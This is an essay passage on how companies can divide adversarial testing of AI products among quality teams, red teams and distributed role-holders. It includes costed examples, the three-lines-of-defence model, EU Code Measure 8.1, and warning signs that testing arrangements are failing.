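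Specialists who depend on goodwill also tend to work with the teams that welcome them. Ali and colleagues found that ethics specialists worked closely with teams that cared and sometimes gave up on those that were indifferent or annoyed. Suppose a company has ten product teams, and the specialists give up on four. If serious failures were equally common across teams, 40% of them would be in products the specialists never examine. If the four neglected teams produce failures at twice the rate of the others, which seems quite possible, the share rises to 57%. An executive who assigns the specialists' hours can send them to unwelcoming teams as well.

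Adversarial work that a company can depend on therefore requires resources, but resources alone are not enough. Rakova's volunteers showed that a single discovery may need no budget, but re-examining every release, including the dull ones and those with hostile managers, takes paid hours. Money also leaves other obstacles in place. Ruster's literature review, *Responsible AI Practices*, lists power to act and organisational culture among four common barriers. When Rakova and colleagues took their early findings to a workshop, several of the 13 discussion groups wanted people at many levels to be able to stop an AI system without anyone being able to overrule them.

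Assigned time should probably go first to people who are already motivated. If the retailer's fraud investigator has been testing the chatbot in the evenings because late-parcel claims worry her, the retailer should offer her the forty hours first. It should also write down that the hours are assigned to the task, so that they pass to someone else when she leaves.

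## How the three arrangements can be combined, with a costed example

Even if the retailer gives its fraud investigator forty hours, it still needs someone to test her suspicions, someone to rerun the tests at every release and someone to decide on the launch date. Few people who have considered the question would assign all of this work to one group.

MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 12 AI experts whether a single function should manage responsible AI (RAI), which includes adversarial work. Half agreed or strongly agreed, according to the Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*. The article counts 11 of the 12 as wanting some mixture, in which a central team sets standards and answers for the whole effort while product teams and other departments do the daily work. However, its chart shows only that 92% mentioned central management in their written answers.

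Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership strongly disagreed with centralising. She argued that sending every project through the same checks hinders complex projects, and that each unit should take the role that suits its expertise. Paula Goldman of Salesforce was neutral. She thought that engineering, security, product and legal staff had to handle different parts of the work, but that somebody needed to see all of it.

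Sonna's argument is strong for imagining failures, since a central team would probably not know what the retailer's courier does when it leaves a parcel with a neighbour. It is weaker for deciding on a release, because she doesn't say in her published answer who would settle a disagreement between two units.

The panel offers twelve opinions but no results from companies that tried either approach. "Both" is also an easy answer, because it doesn't say who does what. MIT Sloan Management Review advises companies to define the central team's decision rights, because otherwise the team will have responsibility without authority. It also warns that a team with too broad a remit becomes a bottleneck. If the retailer's central team had to review every use of a chatbot to tidy up an email, it would have little time left for the refund agent.

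### Three lines of defence

Risk managers divide such work more precisely, using a model called the three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies it to AI companies. The first line is the people who build and sell the product and manage the risks it creates. The second line gives them specialist help, monitors how they manage those risks and challenges them. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

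Distributed roles mostly belong in the first line, because designers and engineers examine their own work. A quality team is somewhere between the first and second. A dedicated red team can be in the second line if it helps product teams before launch, as Microsoft's does, but it can also work for the third. Schuett suggests that auditors could engage a red team to find out whether the first two lines have missed anything. The board would then learn something from any failure the red team finds about the staff who should have caught it, as well as about the product.

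The model seems to date from the late 1990s or early 2000s and spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence covers only internal audit. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. This is weak evidence because an audit can reassure managers without reducing risk.

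The best argument for the model is that it exposes gaps in risk coverage. Schuett describes how two teams can each wrongly assume that the other is handling a risk, and writing down who belongs in which line makes that mistake easier to spot. A company could get much of this benefit from a one-page list of names and duties.

### Measure 8.1 of the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses a similar structure. The code is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the AI Act, which CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, calls a strong incentive to sign. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter, which includes Measure 8.1, say they assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*).

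Measure 8.1 defines four responsibilities. A board committee or an independent council oversees how the company handles risk. The executives who run research or product development own the risks and delegate parts of the job to their managers. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work. Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance, meaning evidence about whether the whole system is adequate.

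The executive who monitors the risks must not also run research, product development or any other core business that may produce them. A research chief who monitored her own models would have to report her own mistakes. Judging by her title, OpenAI's new vice-president of research and safety would be hard to fit into this role, though the company may have given it to someone else. Google's global affairs department, which took over the responsibility team in August, would fit more easily because it doesn't build models. But the rule doesn't address the other concern about that move, which is that the department's job is to persuade governments to trust Google.

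The rule is also less strict than it looks, because it is part of only one way to satisfy Measure 8.1, and a signatory can argue that a different structure suits it better. Smaller firms need only one executive who supports and monitors the work, and that person may also run research. In October 2026, the European Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, published a legal analysis titled *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 as the part of the Code still most in need of clarification, more than a year after the Code came out.

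### One name for each duty

The retailer doesn't have to follow the Code, but it can borrow the idea of separating the people who own a risk from those who monitor it. The table divides the five duties among the retailer's quality team, a red team led by one full-time specialist, and role-holders (staff in other disciplines who have a defined part of the work), with one person accountable for each duty.

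| Duty | Quality team | Red team | Role-holders | Accountable person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining failures | Lists old failures that could return | Suggests failures seen in other products | Explain what could go wrong in their own field | Elena, the fraud investigator |
| Testing for them | Runs the stored tests and explores each release | Carries out longer operations | Supply real cases and say which answers are wrong | Mei, the red-team lead |
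| Deciding whether a finding blocks release | Measures how often the failure happens | Explains how much harm it could do | Advise on the law, customers and costs | Ruth, the operations director |
| Getting it fixed | Reproduces the failure for the engineers | Looks for ways around the fix | Change the design, wording, data or code | Daniel, the head of product |
| Checking that it stays fixed | Repeats the test at every release | Tries the same failure on other products | Report changes in laws, policies and data | Omar, the quality lead |

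Elena can't imagine every failure herself. She is accountable for holding the meetings where people discuss them and for following up the open questions.

Ruth runs none of the AI products, in line with the rule in Measure 8.1. Under a strict version of the three lines, Daniel, who owns the risk, would make the release decision and Ruth could only challenge him. The retailer has a good reason to depart from that, because Daniel would be under the same sort of pressure as OpenAI's managers, who heard their testers' doubts about GPT-4o and released it anyway.

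The drawback is that Ruth then makes decisions she is supposed to monitor, so somebody has to check on her. Once a year, a board member could pick ten findings at random and trace what happened to each. This would take a day or two, and it is roughly what a smaller firm's board should do under the Code.

Critics say such systems blur accountability. Schuett quotes one complaint about the three lines, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The table lists five people in charge, and a failure stays out of the product only if all five do their part. If each does so 90% of the time, the retailer will find, fix and keep out only 59% of the failures it could have dealt with.

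Every arrangement involves handovers. Even a red team that owned all the work would need an engineer to write the fix and a manager to delay the launch, and a mixed arrangement at least has to name these people. A more serious danger is that a finding gets lost between two of them, because Mei thinks she has passed it to Daniel while Daniel thinks she is still investigating. The retailer could therefore keep a single list in which each finding has one current owner, who changes only when the next person accepts the finding in writing. Until Daniel accepts it, the finding is still Mei's, so she has a reason to follow up with him.

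Schuett reports another criticism, harder to answer, that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show. Mei and Omar should therefore be able to read transcripts and customer complaints without asking Daniel's staff for them.

### What 660 days can buy

Suppose the retailer has 300 staff and three AI products: the refund chatbot, a shopping assistant and an agent that orders stock. It makes 24 releases a year and sets aside 1% of its staff's time for adversarial work. That is 660 person-days a year, or three full-time posts of 220 days each. At $100 an hour and eight hours a day, it costs $528,000 a year.

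| Arrangement | What the retailer gets | What it goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Quality team only | 27.5 days of testing for each release | Anyone free to follow a suspicion across several releases |
| Red team only | 11 operations of 60 days, covering 11 releases | Adversarial testing of the other 13 releases |
| Distributed roles only | 30 people with 22 days each | Testers from outside the product, and anyone to look after the tests |
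| A mix | 220 days of release testing, about 9 per release; 240 days for four operations; 200 days for ten role-holders | Two-thirds of the release testing in the first row and seven of the operations in the second |

In the combined arrangement, release testing costs $176,000, the four operations cost $192,000 and the role-holders cost $160,000. Nine days per release is not much time: if an automated judge wrongly flags 150 of 3,000 test conversations, reading those 150 at ten minutes each takes three of the nine days.

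The retailer can estimate whether it has given up too much testing. Suppose its releases contain 20 serious failures a year that release testing could find, and every nine days or so of testing finds half of those that remain. The quality team would find 17 or 18 of them working alone, but only ten in the mix. To make up the difference, the operations and the role-holders would have to find about eight serious failures that the quality team would have missed.

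If testers find 80% of the failures in the first nine days instead of half, the retailer misses fewer than four failures by moving the rest of the time elsewhere. Omar can learn which estimate is closer by recording the day on which testers find each failure. If they often find serious failures on the eighth and ninth days, they probably need more time.

The red team in this example is also very small. The 240 days would cover Mei full-time and 20 days of help from colleagues. She will work on three products, while Microsoft's team has tested more than a hundred, so she won't recognise many failures from experience. An outside firm would recognise more. If it charges $1,600 a day, the retailer could replace one of the four operations with 30 days of the firm's time.

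### When managers take back half the role-holders' time

The ten role-holders are an engineer from each product, two subject-matter experts, and one person each from product management, support, legal, data and design. Each has 20 days a year. They spend twelve at monthly one-day reviews, where they go through new features before anyone builds them, and the other eight preparing material and answering the testers' questions.

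This time is the easiest to cut in a busy year, because nobody has to dismiss anyone or cancel a contract, and each manager takes back only ten days. Together they take back 100 days, worth $80,000, or about 15% of the total budget.

The retailer could lose much more than 15% of the benefit. It needed four people, from data, engineering, support and fraud investigation, to catch the failure involving the neighbour's parcel. If each now attends half the reviews, and their absences are unrelated, all four will be at only one review in sixteen, so the chance of catching such a failure at the feature's review falls from near certainty to about 6%. For a failure that takes two people's knowledge to spot, the chance falls to 25%.

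If the retailer has to save the time, it would do better to cancel every second review and insist that everyone attend the rest. Half the features would then get a proper review. Written notes from absent colleagues would help too, but those colleagues couldn't answer questions that come up during the review.

The quality team's work would also suffer, because if the support specialist had no time to collect real conversations about late parcels, the testers would have to search at random.

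### A ten-person start-up

A ten-person start-up that spent the same 1% of its time on adversarial work would have 22 days a year, less than half the time one 60-day operation takes, so it needs to spend a larger share. One engineer working on it every Friday would use 44 days a year, or 2% of the company's time.

The start-up will have distributed roles because everyone there has more than one job. It should still name one person for each duty, even if the same person has several. An engineer can talk to the founder directly, so release authority is less of a problem than at a larger company. Independence is a bigger problem, because everyone helped to build the product and may own shares in the company. The start-up could spend its outside budget on a few days of testing before the product gains a new ability, such as making payments. It should also automate its regression tests, because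 people are likely to forget to run them in the week of a launch.

### A regulated firm

A bank that uses AI to assess loan applicants needs better records. If the bank is the system's provider, it will have to comply with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including the requirement for a quality management system, from December 2027 under the EU's postponed timetable. It probably already has a risk department and internal auditors. Schuett cites a 2021 survey of chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland in which 96% of financial institutions had adopted the three lines.

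With the same 660 days and 24 releases, the bank might allocate 330 days to release testing and records, 180 to three red-team operations, 110 to role-holders and 40 to internal audit. Each release would then get nearly 14 days, but the bank would run one fewer operation and cut the role-holders' time by almost half. Schuett advises large technology companies to set up an AI sub-team within their existing internal audit team, or assign the work to one or more of its members, instead of creating a separate AI audit team. This seems just as sensible for a bank.

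The bank's main risk is that it will document its testing well but not test deeply enough. Schuett notes that people in other industries often think internal audit intervenes too late. Before a launch, the auditors could use some of their 40 days to check whether the testers had enough time and whether anyone acted on what they found.

### A frontier developer

A failure in one of the most advanced models can reach every product built on it, including the retailer's chatbot. The companies that develop such models therefore need large standing red teams, outside testers and somebody to audit both. In December 2025, few had publicly promised all three. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' published safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight scored zero for having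 an executive risk officer, and seven for internal audit.

These scores measure what the companies wrote down, so a developer with a good audit team and a vague policy would score badly. Scores were higher for release decisions, with ten of the twelve companies getting at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But Stelling and colleagues also found that the policies often don't make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it.

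Anthropic scored highest on the risk officer, with 75%, for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this person belonged to the first line or the second. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* leaves this partly unclear, because the officer approves decisions about developing and releasing models, which is first-line work, but also oversees how the company carries out the policy and whether the work has enough resources.

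This arrangement has the advantage of making one named person responsible, but that person also interprets the rules for their own decisions. Anthropic has added some protection. Staff can report a suspected breach to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and a report about the officer's own conduct goes to at least one board member. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures. The reviewer can establish that Anthropic carried out the assessments it promised, but doesn't check whether the results were good.

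Internal auditors could look more deeply. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of governance, of the systems around a model and of the model itself. Governance audits are cheap, barely slow a release and stay valid longest. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most and go out of date quickly. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in an in-house chief auditor who brings in outside specialists, because the company can keep its most sensitive information inside. They cite 2024 data showing a major release about every 110 days. At that pace, an auditor who examined one release a year would miss about two in three.

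Developers now have more reason to get this right. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It can fine a company or order it to withdraw a model, according to a Chinese news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). As a starting point, developers can adapt METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which has sections on responsibilities, resources and risk culture.

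### Signs that an arrangement is failing

A company can notice a failing arrangement before customers do if somebody checks a few simple records every month. At the retailer, Ruth could do this in an hour.

If a finding has had no owner for a week, a handover has failed. The age of the oldest open finding is more useful than the total number, because a good red team will keep the total high. If most of the old findings are waiting for Daniel to accept them, he may need more engineers or a firmer instruction from the chief executive.

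If a fixed failure returns in the same product, Omar's regression test was missing, badly written or switched off, and better tests are needed. If the failure turns up in another product, the test may be fine, but nobody told the other team, so someone like Mei is needed to carry findings from one product to the next.

**Cancelled hours.** The ten role-holders should have used about 100 of their 200 days by the end of June. If they have used only 40, Ruth knows with six months left that the reviews are not happening as planned. She should also look for deadlines that keep moving. In the first year of its safety policy, Anthropic finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month limit, then extended the limit to six months, explaining that rushed evaluations were of lower quality (Anthropic, 2026). The explanation is reasonable, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it,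 but a company that was losing interest in testing could give the same one. Ruth should therefore ask whether the extra time improved the evaluations.

A year without a failed test would suggest that somebody has loosened the tests or stopped running them. Suppose the quality team runs 200 regression tests at each of the 24 releases, and all of them resemble the refund test, which wrongly fails a sound release about once in a thousand times. Even if every product is sound, the team should expect about five false alarms a year, and it has less than a 1% chance of seeing none. Omar can check a test by putting an old fault back into a private copy of the chatbot and seeing whether the test fails.

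Some problems won't appear in any of these records. Measure 8.3 of the Code, on risk culture, suggests anonymous surveys of whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know where to take them. The retailer, which has 300 staff, would have to survey more than its ten role-holders, because ten people could easily guess which of them had complained.
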